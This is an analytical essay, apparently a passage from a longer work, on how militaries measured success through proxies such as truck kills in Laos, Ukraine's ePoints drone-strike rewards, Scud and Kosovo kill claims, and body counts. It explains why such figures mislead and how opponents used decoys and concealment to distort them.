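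The data turned out to be more useful than this history suggests. The political scientists Stathis Kalyvas and Matthew Kocher used them in a 2009 article in the *Journal of Peace Research* to study where each side used violence against civilians. They found that the insurgents killed selectively mainly where they had the upper hand but not full control, while indiscriminate violence by the government and the Americans fell mostly on the areas that the insurgents held most firmly. Meaningless grades would be unlikely to produce so clear a pattern, and a theory of civil war that Kalyvas had published earlier predicted much of it. (The information on violence came largely from the same questionnaires, so an adviser's general impression of a hamlet could have colored both.)

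Both judgments of the system can be correct, because they concern different uses. If every adviser rates hamlets half a grade too high, the ranking barely changes, and a researcher comparing one hamlet with another loses little. But the share of the population living in "secure" hamlets, which is what Washington wanted to know, comes out too high. If the inflation grows from year to year, the reported share rises as it would if security were improving.

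### From supplies to trucks

The campaign in Laos was meant to cut the flow of men and supplies to the South, but nobody could directly observe whether it did, a difficulty planners had warned of in 1966. According to Nalty, the seven successive Commando Hunt operations that the Air Force ran from the fall of 1968 to the spring of 1972 also sought to prevent a North Vietnamese offensive while American troops withdrew. Aircraft attacked roads, storage areas, waterways and pipelines as well as vehicles, but trucks destroyed or damaged became the campaign's main measure of success because staffs could add them up every morning.

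Even an accurate total would have been a poor guide. If *N* trucks set out, each carrying *c* tons, and aircraft destroy a share *k* of them before they arrive, then

$$\text{trucks destroyed} = kN, \qquad \text{tons delivered} = c\,(1-k)\,N$$

Under the planners' assumptions of 90 trucks a day, two tons per truck and a 30 percent loss rate, aircraft destroy 27 trucks and the other 63 deliver 126 tons. If the North Vietnamese send 130 trucks instead, aircraft destroy 39 and the other 91 deliver 182 tons, so kills and deliveries both rise by 44 percent. As long as the loss rate stays the same, the kill total only measures traffic, and it is highest in the seasons when the enemy moves the most. To learn whether the loss rate was rising, the Air Force needed to know the total number of trucks, including those that passed no sensor. An empty truck returning north also counted as much as a full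 one going south, although destroying it stopped no supplies that day.

Nalty concludes that jungle, enemy resilience, limited technology and poor knowledge of the trail kept Commando Hunt from doing more than inconveniencing the enemy. A defender of the bombing could reply that the North Vietnamese invasion of 1972 came years after the campaign began and failed to overrun the South. The bombing may have contributed to both, but counting burnt trucks can't establish whether it did.

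### Points for drone strikes

Ukraine has built a proxy metric into the supply of weapons. Its Army of Drones Bonus program, usually called ePoints, began as a pilot in August 2024. Units earn points for hits they can prove on video and spend them in Brave1 Market, a government online store that sells drones, ground robots and jamming equipment. A claim normally requires footage from the attacking drone as it closes on the target and from a second drone that shows the result (Shevko 2025, *Ukraine's drone war gets gamified*). Crews upload both videos to Delta, the armed forces' battlefield-management software. Analysts in Kyiv then check each claim and record the target as hit or destroyed, according to the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*.

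The exact values are now classified. A Telegraph report that Low (2026) reposted on his blog in January listed 8 points for wounding a soldier, 12 for killing one, 25 for a drone operator, 40 for a tank and 50 for a rocket launcher. Capturing a soldier with a drone earned 120. Al-Majdalani adds that evacuating a wounded comrade by ground robot earns more than hitting an infantry position, so the scheme does not reward destruction alone.

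The government changes these values to steer the war. It raised the reward for killing an infantryman from two or three points to six and then to 12, as Russia came to rely on small assault groups. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Updated e-Points system* extended the 2026 scheme to snipers, mobile air-defense crews and army aviation, and added a multiplier for new ways of using unmanned systems. In April the ministry set the reward for killing a drone operator at twice that for an infantryman. *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones* (Laichter, 2026) reports that the ministry announced on December 4 that short-range air-defense units would earn five times as much for downing a jet-powered attack drone as for an ordinary one with a piston engine.

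Soldiers respond to the point values. Mykhailo Fedorov, who created the scheme and is now defense minister, said that the increase from two points to six had doubled the number of enemies killed in a month, according to Euromaidan Press. Some of that increase could come from better filming and reporting of kills that would have happened anyway, and some from Russia sending more infantry. But *Ukraine's "e-Points" Are Steering Drone Teams Towards Higher Value Targets* (Low, 2026) reprints a Business Insider report in which Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, also credits the scheme with changing behavior, saying it sends crews after harder targets, including trucks more than 100 kilometers behind the front. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone pilot who now analyzes his regiment's operations, agreed that it was "absolutely" changing what soldiers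 attacked.

Wrong point values therefore lead crews to pursue the wrong targets. Shevko reports that in the early months, when hitting infantry earned few points, some crews chased armored vehicles while foot soldiers came dangerously close. After the value of an infantryman rose to 12 points, the drone pilot and officer Oleksandr Karpiuk complained that a skilled drone operator, though far more dangerous, was worth 3.2, and that nobody had a reason to hunt air-defense systems any more. Other units kept intelligence from their neighbors or moved drones out of quiet sectors. A soldier told the BBC that units spent too much time claiming each other's hits and deliberately struck already disabled vehicles.

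These are individual complaints, and nobody seems to have published figures on how common such behavior is. Colonel Yuriy Fedorenko, who commands a drone regiment, blames a minority of selfish commanders and describes two units that each insisted the other take credit for a shared kill. In a Guardian report, *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes ‘viral’*, another commander says the competition stops as soon as the Russians attack. The government has corrected several faults soldiers pointed out, including the number of points awarded for a drone operator, whereas American headquarters in Vietnam did not routinely revise its measures in public. Still, crews had fought under the old points list for some time before each correction.

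The noise calculation applies here too, since the scheme sends equipment to the highest scorers. Part of a top score reflects luck, and part reflects a busy sector and a good stock of drones. Luck evens out over several months, but the other advantages don't. One pilot compared the scheme to football's Premier League, in which a team without the starting equipment never catches up. A headquarters that treats the ranking as a measure of skill will expect too much from the leaders and may leave a capable unit in a quiet sector short of equipment.

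### What video confirmation repairs

Video is most effective against falsification. A Ukrainian crew can't radio in a round number, as Schwarzkopf did, and a second camera makes it harder to pass off a near miss as a kill. Others can also use the footage to re-examine a strike later. The Lieber Institute's *Ready Soldier One* (2025), by two US Army lawyers, describes this as an aid to compliance with the law of war, but notes that crews may be free to omit strikes that look questionable. Russian channels have circulated a video alleging that soldiers upload old or AI-generated clips. *Russian propaganda spreads AI-generated fake investigation*, from Ukraine's state news agency, Ukrinform, attributes the allegation to a disinformation campaign. Neither the allegation nor the denial comes from an independent source.

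Outsiders have little means of checking the totals. Military Times (2026) reports 819,737 confirmed drone hits in 2025, and *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (Averre, 2026) reports more than 2 million by mid-November 2026. The monthly figure rose from about 105,800 in January to 257,264 in October. A hit means only that the drone struck its target, which may have survived. The casualty figures combine the dead with the seriously wounded, some of whom may fight again.

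The requirement for two videos also excludes real successes. One pilot told Shevko that his crew had recently taken out 11 infantrymen, seven motorcycles and three other vehicles. He said one of the two recordings is often missing because a feed dies before impact or the second drone is busy elsewhere. Crews who flew 10 to 15 kilometers behind the front often could not confirm anything. The archive therefore overrepresents targets that are easy to film. Most of the five million annotated images that Ukraine uses to train target-recognition software come from Delta, so software trained on this archive will probably be weakest on the targets that crews rarely managed to film.

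Camera footage of a hit cannot show whether it mattered militarily. Vitaliy Deynega, who founded a large Ukrainian military charity, objected that pilots earn no points for keeping a town from being surrounded. According to dev.ua's *With the weight of ePoints*, he believes priorities now come from the points table rather than from the commander and the situation at the front.

The largest uncertainty is whether killing soldiers faster than they can be replaced will win the war, an assumption that also underlay the body count. In January 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky called about 50,000 Russian losses a month the "optimal level", because that would exceed the reinforcements Russia could send. This is the same logic of attrition, with much better evidence for the losses. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026) reports a Ukrainian figure of more than 35,200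 for April, and Fedorov's statement that Russia had lost more troops than it could mobilize for five months in a row. Franz-Stefan Gady, a military analyst in Vienna, thought it reasonable to assume that losses exceeded recruitment, but noted that the Russian force was "not significantly shrinking" and that Russia would not run out of men. Michael Kofman of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace expected the losses to slow Russian operations, but did not think killing infantry alone would win the war.

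Changes in territorial control are better evidence of military effect because they don't depend on anyone's points. Black Bird Group, a Finnish organization that analyzes the war, judged in spring 2026 that Russia's offensive momentum had clearly diminished since late 2025 and that Ukrainian advances outweighed Russian gains. Drone strikes presumably contributed a good deal to that, but territorial changes alone don't show how much was due to drones and how much to the infantry, artillery and better coordination that Ukraine was using at the same time.

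## Kill claims and how they were checked

A kill claim is a report that a strike has destroyed a target, made before or without independent confirmation. In the winter of 1970–71, American crews over Laos often had only a flash on a dim screen as evidence, and the Air Force added up their reports to a total of more than 20,000 trucks. Ukrainian crews now have to back their claims with two videos.

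### How a hit becomes a kill

A weapon hits a target if it strikes it, damages the target if it then needs repair, and destroys the target if nobody can repair it. The strike has a military effect only if the enemy can do less afterwards. For example, if a shell bursts in a North Vietnamese truck carrying rice, the bags may absorb most of the blast, and the truck drives on with a torn bed. If the shell wrecks the engine, the driver loses a night or a week. If the truck burns out, it is lost for good, but North Vietnamese troops in the South may still eat on time because another truck brings rice.

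Even real destruction can have little lasting effect. In the summer of 1970 the North Vietnamese were floating drums of supplies down the Banghiang River in Laos, where dikes and jetties of stone or bamboo kept the channel deep. According to Nalty, American crews reported destroying 54 of the 140 structures on one stretch. Reconnaissance showed that the North Vietnamese had repaired all of them by November.

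A Seventh Air Force regulation of February 1970 described a destroyed truck as one that a strike had left unusable and irreparable. The crews who made most of the claims used a looser rule. They flew the AC-130 gunship, a four-engine transport plane that circled its target at night and fired sideways with 40 mm and 20 mm guns. As Cole (1971), in *Fixed Wing Gunships in SEA*, an Air Force report on Southeast Asia, explains, these crews could count a truck as destroyed once their sensors showed a direct hit by a 40 mm shell, even if nothing burned. A 40 mm shell that landed "one mil low" counted as damage. A mil is an angle of about a thousandth of a radian, so at a range of 12,000 feet it corresponds to a miss of

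$$12{,}000\ \text{ft} \times 0.001 = 12\ \text{ft}$$

A crew could therefore claim a damaged truck for a shell that burst 12 feet away from it.

Claims were stated with more certainty as they moved up the chain of command, which didn't require anyone to lie. An operator saw an impact, and the crew recorded a destroyed truck. Headquarters added destroyed and damaged trucks together and published one figure. Analysts converted the reported losses into tons of supplies, and generals quoted the share of the enemy's supplies that bombing had stopped.

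Some of the officers involved believed the figures. Colonel William Fairbrother, who commanded a special operations wing, insisted that his crews had destroyed the trucks they claimed, because they counted a truck as a kill only if it exploded or burned. He may have been right about his own wing, but the rule for AC-130s let crews claim a truck that had not exploded or burned.

### Twenty thousand trucks

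Commando Hunt V, the fifth of the seven bombing campaigns in Laos, ran from October 10, 1970, to April 30, 1971. The Seventh Air Force reported that aircraft had destroyed or damaged 20,926 trucks in that time. It had reported about 10,000 for the previous dry season and 6,000 for the one before.

The AC-130 gunships accounted for 12,741 of the trucks, or 61 percent, although there were only 12 of the aircraft by March 1971 and they flew just 1,437 sorties. Crews of fighters and other attack planes claimed fewer than 4,000 trucks in more than 53,000 sorties. Any flaw in the gunships' counting rule therefore affected most of the total. Strikes on convoys based only on sensor predictions added very little. According to Project CHECO (2020), a wartime Air Force study now online, crews on those missions reported 338 trucks destroyed in 2,586 strikes between October and April. Over a slightly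 different period, weather completely hid the results of nearly 40 percent of such strikes. Analysts considered the crews' reports conservative but had no other measure.

At the end of the campaign, intelligence analysts at Task Force Alpha, which ran the sensor network, estimated that about 3,375 trucks were operating in southern Laos at any given time. The claims came to about 6.2 times that number. If the claims were accurate and the fleet stayed the same size, aircraft hit the average truck once every 33 days.

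This comparison suggests that the claims were too high, but it can't prove it. The 3,375 is the number of trucks present at one time, whereas the 20,926 built up over nearly seven months, while replacements kept arriving from North Vietnam. A truck damaged in November could be back on the road in December, and a crew could truthfully report hitting it again. The analysts had also based the fleet estimate partly on sensors that covered a small share of the roads, so there may have been more trucks than they thought.

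The nightly figures don't look absurd either. Between 50 and 60 percent of the trucks, or roughly 1,700 to 2,000, were on the road each night. Claims averaged 103 a day, or 5 to 6 percent of the trucks on the road. An officer who read one night's report would have had little reason to object, because the problem shows up only in the total over many nights.

But repairs can't explain the trucks that crews listed as destroyed. The AC-130 squadron's records for November through April list 10,319 trucks destroyed and 2,733 damaged. The total of 13,052 is slightly more than headquarters credited to the same aircraft for a period three weeks longer. The destroyed trucks alone equal three times the estimated fleet. North Vietnam had acquired fewer than 6,000 trucks a year from 1968 through 1970. To replace its losses to this one squadron, it would have had to import trucks at more than three times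 that rate or draw heavily on those it already had at home.

In the spring of 1971, an Air Force liaison officer reported that the gunship claims were the hottest subject in the theater. He wrote that North Vietnam should have run out of trucks if the intelligence on them was correct, and added, "The trucks continue to roll however." General William Momyer, who had commanded the Seventh Air Force earlier in the war, later said that claims had at times exceeded the enemy's whole truck inventory by a factor of two.

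In February 1971 South Vietnamese troops invaded Laos to attack the supply depots around the town of Tchepone. South Vietnam's general staff told the country's president that the operation had destroyed more than 170,000 tons of ammunition. Project CHECO notes that only 160,000 tons of supplies of every kind had entered Laos from North Vietnam during three dry-season campaigns combined. An army can't lose more than it has brought in, so this claim was impossible rather than just very hard to believe, as the truck claims were.

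### Videotape and a firing range

Seventh Air Force staff tried to check the claims during the campaign. AC-130 crews recorded video from their low-light television or infrared sensor, and photo interpreters reviewed the tapes. They could verify no more than half of the reported hits on trucks.

The other half may still have been true. Fires and exploding shells blinded the cameras, so the tapes were probably least useful for the trucks that burned, which were the most likely to be real losses. But the tapes came from the same sensors the crew had used to make the claim. If a crew had mistaken a wreck from the previous week for a parked truck, an interpreter viewing the same picture could easily have made the same mistake. Verifying a hit also didn't establish whether the truck would ever run again.

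Cole's monthly figures give a rough idea of how much the loose rule added to the claims. In March 1971 the AC-130s claimed 3,339 trucks destroyed and reported 1,294 fires and 1,001 further explosions. Even if each fire and explosion came from a different truck, they would account for only 2,295 trucks. Unless crews sometimes recorded a single fire for several trucks, at least 1,044 trucks, or 31 percent of those claimed, were counted as destroyed without burning or blowing up.

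Air Force engineers already had a stricter standard. A March 5, 1971 message about 40 mm firing tests classified a direct hit on a truck's cab, bed or hood only as damage unless the truck also caught fire or exploded. It defined damage as a 90 percent chance that repairs would take more than an hour. A truck that needed two hours of repairs would have counted as damaged under that definition, but an AC-130 crew could have listed it as destroyed.

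On April 28 the commander of the Seventh Air Force met with his staff and several of the gunship crews in Saigon. They concluded that the crews were reporting honestly and accurately but that the criteria were questionable. From May 1 a truck counted as destroyed only if it exploded or kept burning. Any other direct hit counted as damage, and a near miss no longer counted. According to Nalty, such reassessments removed about 1,500 trucks from the total for Commando Hunt V, leaving more than 19,000.

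Eleven days later, the Air Force tested the gunship's weapons on a firing range at Bien Hoa in South Vietnam. It parked eight scrapped American army trucks on the range, some with their engines running and two with fuel on board. An AC-130 attacked them with the tactics it used in Laos and hit seven. The two trucks with fuel burned. The evaluators found that direct hits caused anything from a repairable hole to extensive damage, while near misses did little except puncture tires.

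If each of the seven trucks took a 40 mm hit and only the two fuel carriers burned, the old rule would have scored seven kills and the new one two. Eight trucks are a small sample, and the conditions differed from those in Laos. Mud smothered near misses in the test, whereas Cole mentions cases in Laos where trucks blew up even though the shells missed by three or four mils. Trucks on the trail also often carried fuel or ammunition, which would have made them easier to destroy. On the other hand, nobody was shooting at the gunship in the test, and no jungle hid the trucks. Every target was also a truck, so the test measured what a shell does to a vehicle but could not show how often crews in Laos fired at something else.

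After the new rule, the share of trucks that crews listed as destroyed fell, but Cole found no substantial fall in the headline figure, the number of trucks destroyed or damaged per truck attacked. The rule had mainly moved trucks from "destroyed" to "damaged", which doesn't change the combined total.

The evaluators also concluded that the gunships could fix a target's position accurately enough for a reconnaissance plane to photograph the same spot at night. Headquarters could therefore have measured the error rate by picking some claims at random, photographing each site the same night and again the next morning, and working out how many trucks had really burned. The check would have had limits, since the North Vietnamese could tow a wreck under the trees before dawn.

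### Discounts of 30 and 75 percent

Because the error rate had not been measured, skeptics discounted the claims by their own estimates. In April 1971 the staff of a US Senate subcommittee wrote that most American officials, including Air Force officers, cut the claims by about 30 percent, and that the latest annual total greatly exceeded the number of trucks the embassy believed to be in all of North Vietnam. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Defense Intelligence Agency used a formula that cut the claims by 75 percent. For Commando Hunt V, a 30 percent cut leaves about 14,600 trucks, or 4.3 times the estimated fleet, and a 75 percent cut leaves about 5,200, or 1.6 times the fleet.

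The CIA prepared *Logistics Impact of Interdiction Operations in South Laos* (1970), a memorandum for Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, just as Commando Hunt V was starting. The CIA warned that bombing results came mainly from pilot reports and almost inevitably had wide margins of error. It estimated "effective truck losses" in the 1969–70 dry season at 24 a day. The Air Force's claims for that season work out to about 54 a day, so the CIA was accepting fewer than half of them.

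A flat discount is better than no correction, but it corrects only the overall count. Suppose gunship crews overstated their kills fourfold and fighter pilots by a third. Taking 75 percent off every claim would make the gunship figure right but the fighter figure far too low. It would also leave the ranking of the aircraft unchanged, and that ranking influenced what the Air Force bought. The gunships' record as truck killers helped persuade the Air Force to enlarge the gunship fleet from 12 to 18.

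Both the magazine and the critics had reasons to be biased. The CIA had its own agents, whose reports could also be wrong, and congressional staff had political motives. According to the magazine, which belongs to an association that supports the Air Force, the claims may have been high but perhaps not as high as critics alleged. Evidence from the squadron's own rule and the firing range suggests that the number counted as "destroyed" should be cut substantially, though it doesn't establish by exactly how much.

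### How much cargo got through

For Commando Hunt V, the Seventh Air Force estimated that 60,158 tons of cargo had entered Laos and that aircraft had destroyed, or forced the enemy to use up, all but 11.7 percent of it. Nalty records that later estimates were much higher.

| Share of cargo that got through | Source of the estimate | What it covers | Tons, if 60,158 entered Laos |
|---|---|---|---|
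| 11.7 percent | Seventh Air Force, 1971 | Commando Hunt V | about 7,000 |
| About 25 percent | General Momyer, a few years later | Commando Hunt V | about 15,000 |
| More than two thirds | Thomas Thayer, a Pentagon analyst of the war | The trail in general | more than 40,000 |

Thayer's figure covers more than this campaign, so the last row applies his share to the same cargo only to illustrate what it would mean. Still, the highest estimate is nearly six times the lowest. Major General George Keegan, who ran intelligence for the Seventh Air Force in 1968 and 1969, gave an estimate closer to Thayer's. He thought bombing could impede perhaps 10 to 15 percent of the enemy's logistics.

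Estimates could differ so much because nobody weighed the cargo that came out at the southern end. If *I* is the tonnage that entered, *D* the tonnage destroyed and *C* the tonnage used up along the way, then

$$\text{tons that got through} = I - D - C$$

The Seventh Air Force's estimate implies that *D* and *C* together came to about 53,100 tons. The tonnage that got through is a small difference between two large numbers, so a modest error in the losses changes it a lot. If the true losses and consumption were 15 percent lower, or 45,100 tons, the share that got through would rise from 11.7 percent to 25 percent. If they were 62 percent lower, the share would be two thirds. The skeptics' discounts on truck claims were about as large as these adjustments.

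*D* was also the hardest of these quantities to know. The CIA noted that most of the estimated supply losses had traditionally come from secondary explosions and fires, which a strike sets off in whatever it hits. Converting these into tons required assumptions that the agency called questionable though necessarily arbitrary, and the results disagreed with other intelligence. During four weeks of attacks near the Laotian town of Ban Bak in December 1970 and January 1971, crews reported 10,000 explosions and fires. They counted them through cloud and bursting antiaircraft shells, and nobody knew what had blown up, so an explosion could have been a ton of ammunition or one drum of fuel.

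Momyer instead relied on the lack of a major attack in South Vietnam in the spring of 1971. He considered this conclusive proof that the bombing had worked, because American troops were leaving and the South was at its most vulnerable. A Pentagon review group found two possible explanations for the calm. The North Vietnamese might have been short of supplies, or they might have had plenty and been waiting for the Americans to finish leaving. The invasion of March 1972 fits the second explanation rather well, but it doesn't rule out the first, since shortages in 1971 could have delayed an offensive that Hanoi would have preferred to launch earlier.

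Intelligence indicated that about the same volume of supplies entered South Vietnam through Laos in March 1971 as in March 1970. General Creighton Abrams, the American commander in Vietnam, argued that this still showed the bombing was working, because the enemy had been aiming for more in 1971. By that reasoning, the bombing would count as a success whenever the enemy fell short of its goal, even if the volume had risen.

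Thayer also suggested that only about a twentieth of the cargo North Vietnam imported ever started down the trail, which makes the share that got through seem less important. The forces in the South needed little to keep fighting, and they could choose to fight less when supplies ran low. Thayer thought the bombing probably did limit their activity, but only at a fairly high level.

### Truck imports as a check

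The best defense of the truck claims comes from Eduard Mark, an Air Force historian who wrote *Aerial interdiction* (1994). Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes him as finding "a rough correspondence" between the trucks that North Vietnam imported and those the Air Force claimed to have destroyed in Laos. He thought historians could reasonably use the claims as a starting point because no gross discrepancy discredited them at first sight, but he didn't think this proved them.

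Comparing kill claims with truck imports is a sensible check because the import figures did not depend on what pilots saw. The two are close for the early years. North Vietnam imported fewer than 18,000 trucks from 1968 through 1970, and the Air Force claimed about 16,000 destroyed or damaged in the two dry seasons from 1968 to 1970. In the next season claims doubled to 20,000, which would fit the import figures only if imports rose in 1971 to replace the losses.

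Truck imports did rise. In 1971 North Vietnam ordered as many trucks from the Soviet Union alone as it had acquired from all countries in 1970. Nalty, who doesn't mention Mark here, gives two reasons for doubting that these trucks were replacements. About 80 percent of the Soviet trucks arrived at least six weeks before the invasion of March 1972, which suggests that Hanoi was stocking up for losses it expected. North Vietnam's total imports of all goods also nearly tripled in 1971, an increase Nalty considers far too large to have been meant to replace what the bombing had destroyed.

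The underlying difficulty is that imports measure losses only if the fleet stays the same size. If it starts with *F*₀ trucks, gains *I* through imports and ends with *F*₁, then

$$\text{losses from all causes} = F_0 + I - F_1$$

An army preparing to invade wants *F*₁ to be larger than *F*₀, and in that case losses are smaller than imports. The losses also include trucks that wore out on bad roads or were destroyed by bombs outside Laos, and the claims include damaged trucks that needed no replacement. Mark's comparison is therefore compatible with the Air Force's figures and with much lower ones. Nalty's argument about timing is stronger, but it is also compatible with substantial losses in Laos.

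### The hunt for Scud launchers, 1991

By the 1991 war against Iraq, twenty years after Commando Hunt V, American aircraft had much better sensors and could hit a target as small as a window. They hunted the trucks from which Iraqi crews fired Scud ballistic missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia. Aircrews reported destroying about 80 of these mobile launchers, and special forces on the ground claimed about 20 more.

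The Secretary of the Air Force then commissioned an independent review, the *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), directed by the political scientist Eliot Cohen. Its researchers could not confirm that fixed-wing aircraft had destroyed any mobile launchers. They thought most of the claims came from attacks that had destroyed something, but most if not all of the objects appeared to have been decoys, tanker trucks or other vehicles that looked like launchers on radar and infrared sensors.

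The error in Iraq came at a different step than in Laos. In Laos, hardly anyone doubted that the gunships were mostly shooting at trucks, and the dispute was over what happened to the trucks. In Iraq, the bombs probably did destroy what they hit, but the crews misidentified it. A better bomb or a sharper video of the explosion would not have helped them tell whether a burning vehicle was a launcher.

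The survey also explains why launchers were so hard to identify. Aircrews on patrol saw 42 launches, which lit up the night sky for miles, but they located the launcher well enough to drop a bomb only eight times. Iraqi crews drove off within minutes of firing, and an aircraft that arrived after that had to find the launcher among many other vehicles in a dark desert.

The hunt may still have had a military effect. Iraq fired about five Scuds a day in the first ten days of the war and fewer than two a day afterwards. Launch crews who had to hide and hurry probably fired less often, though Iraq may also have been saving missiles. The rate picked up again near the end. The case shows that kill counts can understate a campaign's effect as well as overstate it. The Air Force could not prove that it had destroyed any launchers, but the patrols may have protected people in Tel Aviv and Riyadh.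 Washington also badly wanted to keep Israel out of the war, and a visible effort to stop the Scuds served that purpose whatever the aircraft hit.

### Serbian armor in Kosovo, 1999

From March to June 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslavia to make its forces leave Kosovo, then a province of Serbia. Allied troops entered Kosovo as soon as the bombing stopped, so investigators could check kill claims on the ground, which nobody had been able to do in Laos. The figures fell sharply as the checks became stricter.

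| | Pentagon, June 1999 | Pilots' reports | NATO review, September 1999 | Wrecks found on the ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | about 120 | 181 | 93 | 14 |
| Armored personnel carriers | about 220 | 317 | 153 | 18 |
| Artillery and mortars | up to 450 | 857 | 389 | 20 |

General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander, presented the September review. His staff had checked each of the pilots' reports against cockpit video, satellite and aircraft images, witness accounts and site inspections. They accepted about half of the reported hits. The last column comes from *The Kosovo Cover-Up*, a May 2000 Newsweek article by John Barry and Evan Thomas. It described an Air Force team that had spent weeks searching Kosovo by helicopter and on foot, and it accused the military of suppressing the team's findings. The Pentagon denied this. Its officers replied that the ground search had been only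 one of several sources for the September review, and that Yugoslav troops had hauled away damaged vehicles during the war and when they withdrew.

Both sets of figures can be right, because they measure different things. The 93 tanks in the NATO review are successful strikes, some of which may have left a tank that a crew could repair or tow. The 14 are hulks still there in the summer of 1999. The number of hulks is a minimum for tanks destroyed, and a low one if the Yugoslav army did recover its wrecks. The number of strikes is closer to a maximum, and some of those strikes may have hit decoys. The evidence does not support treating the 93 as a count of tanks destroyed, as the June announcement had done with its figure of 120.

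Investigators could have narrowed the gap between 14 and 93 by comparing the number of tanks Yugoslavia had in Kosovo before the war with the number that drove out afterwards. That comparison requires a good prewar count, but NATO had only estimates, and an error of a few dozen tanks in them would be as large as the number in dispute.

Yugoslavia's president, Slobodan Milošević, accepted NATO's terms in June 1999 with most of his army in Kosovo intact. Historians have generally given more weight to the bombing of Serbia itself, Russia's refusal to back him further and the prospect of a ground invasion than to the army's losses in Kosovo. The number of tanks destroyed, which mattered a great deal in the argument over air power, probably had much less effect on his decision.

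### The unidentified dead of Operation Haymaker

Operation Haymaker was an American special operations campaign against Taliban and al-Qaeda figures in the mountains of northeastern Afghanistan. In October 2015 The Intercept published leaked military slides about the campaign, which Ryan Devereaux analyzed in *Manhunting in the Hindu Kush*. Between January 2012 and February 2013, the campaign's airstrikes killed more than 200 people, 35 of whom were the intended targets. During one five-month period, nearly nine in ten of the people killed were not the intended targets.

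The slides use "jackpot" for a successful strike on the intended person and "enemy killed in action" for the others who died. According to the anonymous source who supplied the documents, the military applied the second label to unidentified men unless evidence emerged after their deaths that they had not been combatants.

The rule for trucks counted a hit as a kill. In this case the deaths were certain, and the rule counted unidentified dead people as enemies. This default makes the record look better the less anyone investigates. Suppose a strike kills a Taliban commander and four men whom nobody can name. If no one visits the village, the record shows one jackpot, four enemies killed and no errors. If someone visits and learns that two of the men were farmers, the record shows two errors. The unit that carried out these strikes had little access to such villages and no obvious reason to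 look for evidence of its own errors.

Some of the dead other than the 35 may have been insurgents, since men who travel with an insurgent commander often are, but the slides don't show how many. From these documents alone, the number of noncombatants killed could be close to zero or well over 100. Only one source describes the labeling rule, though the slides show the label in use. To record the deaths honestly, the military would have needed a third category for people whose identity it did not know. On these figures, that category might have been the largest of the three.

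## How opponents adapted and why the systems did not notice

Adversary adaptation means the changes an opponent makes to avoid, mislead or exhaust a detection system. Its four main forms on the Ho Chi Minh Trail were concealment, deception, rerouting and changes of timing. A truck hidden under trees is missing from the truck count, a dummy truck adds to it, and a truck on a new road is missing until somebody finds the road. If convoys leave earlier in the evening, the sensors still register them, but the aircraft may not be there.

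### Trellises, rivers and twilight

The North Vietnamese ran their roads under the jungle canopy wherever they could. Where the trees were thin, they hung vines and fresh branches on trellises over the road. By the cease-fire of January 1973, according to Nalty, a driver could travel the length of the trail under cover, except when fording a stream or crossing a bridge built below the surface. Some concealment was aimed at the ignition detectors carried by the newest gunships and some of the ground sensors. Prisoners said that the North Vietnamese tried wrapping ignition systems in metal foil, and some of the trucks arriving by 1971 had diesel engines, which the detectors could not pick up.

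North Vietnamese troops also built decoy truck parks of wood and canvas, visible from the air but not obvious enough to make a pilot suspicious. They put cans of fuel in wrecked trucks so that gunfire would start a blaze that blinded infrared sensors and looked like a kill. One American sensor detected people by chemical traces of sweat and urine, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the North Vietnamese hung buckets of urine in the trees and drove animals up the trail. A North Vietnamese general, Dinh Duc Thieu, said his side could tell a sensor drop from a bombing run by the aircraft's shallower dive, which showed the troops roughly where to search. Nalty suggests, only as a possibility, that they could then have played a recording of truck noise to a sensor.

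Rerouting took supplies off the known roads and sometimes off roads altogether. On the rivers, crews launched fuel drums and watertight bags at dusk and let them drift about ten miles a day. Floating cargo made no noise or vibration that would set off a sensor, and the gunships had no equipment designed to find it. By the end of 1970, six four-inch plastic fuel pipelines also ran into Laos, and a single air strike could not cut one for longer than 18 hours. Fuel sent by pipe did not need trucks, so the pipelines reduced the traffic that sensors could count without reducing the fuel supply. Colonel Charles Morrison of the Seventh Air Force staff said the importance of these alternatives was "a hard thing to get across to people, they are so truck oriented".

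In the last campaign, Commando Hunt VII, which ran from November 1971 to March 1972, the North Vietnamese changed when they sent their trucks. Traffic had previously peaked after eight in the evening, when darkness hid the gunships and their sensors worked best. It now peaked in the late afternoon and at dusk, when infrared and television equipment performed poorly and gunners on the ground could see a black-painted gunship against the pale sky. The fighter-bombers that patrolled by day had already returned to base, because their schedule suited the ground crews' shift change.

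In this case the Americans knew about the shift, because Task Force Alpha's sensors had recorded it, but they couldn't do much about it. By the end of the campaign almost a quarter of all activations came in daylight, most of them on western routes under thick canopy. General Slay sent gunships out at dawn and dusk, flying at about 12,500 feet to stay above the lighter guns. Heavier guns drove them higher, where their sensors were less useful, and by the end of January he had given up on these flights.

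### Decoys in Kosovo and Ukraine

Yugoslav troops in Kosovo faced much better sensors in 1999, but simple decoys still worked. The Newsweek article that disputed NATO's tank count also described fake artillery made from black logs on old truck wheels, and a fake missile launcher made from the metal-lined paper used for milk cartons. To protect one important bridge, the Yugoslavs stretched plastic sheeting across the river nearby as a fake bridge, which NATO aircraft "destroyed" many times. As with the supposed Scud launchers in Iraq, the bombs hit what the pilots aimed at, but the pilots had misidentified the targets.

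Ukraine has used wooden decoys of HIMARS, an American truck-mounted rocket launcher. The Washington Post reported in August 2022 that the decoys had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles within a few weeks. An American diplomat told the newspaper that Russia had claimed to hit more of the launchers than the United States had sent. This comparison revealed the error because the number sent did not depend on what Russian crews saw.

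Decoys can also exhaust a defense. By 2025 Russia was routinely mixing cheap unarmed drones with the armed ones in its night attacks, and Ukraine's air force usually reported both kinds in one total. Suppose defenders stop 80 of 100 armed drones one night. On a later night Russia sends 100 armed drones and 100 decoys, and the overstretched defenders stop 95 of the decoys but only 75 of the armed drones. The reported success rate rises from 80 to 85 percent, although five more armed drones get through.

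### How performance can seem to improve

Concealment also raises the system's success rate among the trucks it detects, even without decoys. The trucks most likely to disappear from view were already the hardest to hit, because their drivers are the most careful or their roads have the best cover. The trucks the system still counts are easier targets.

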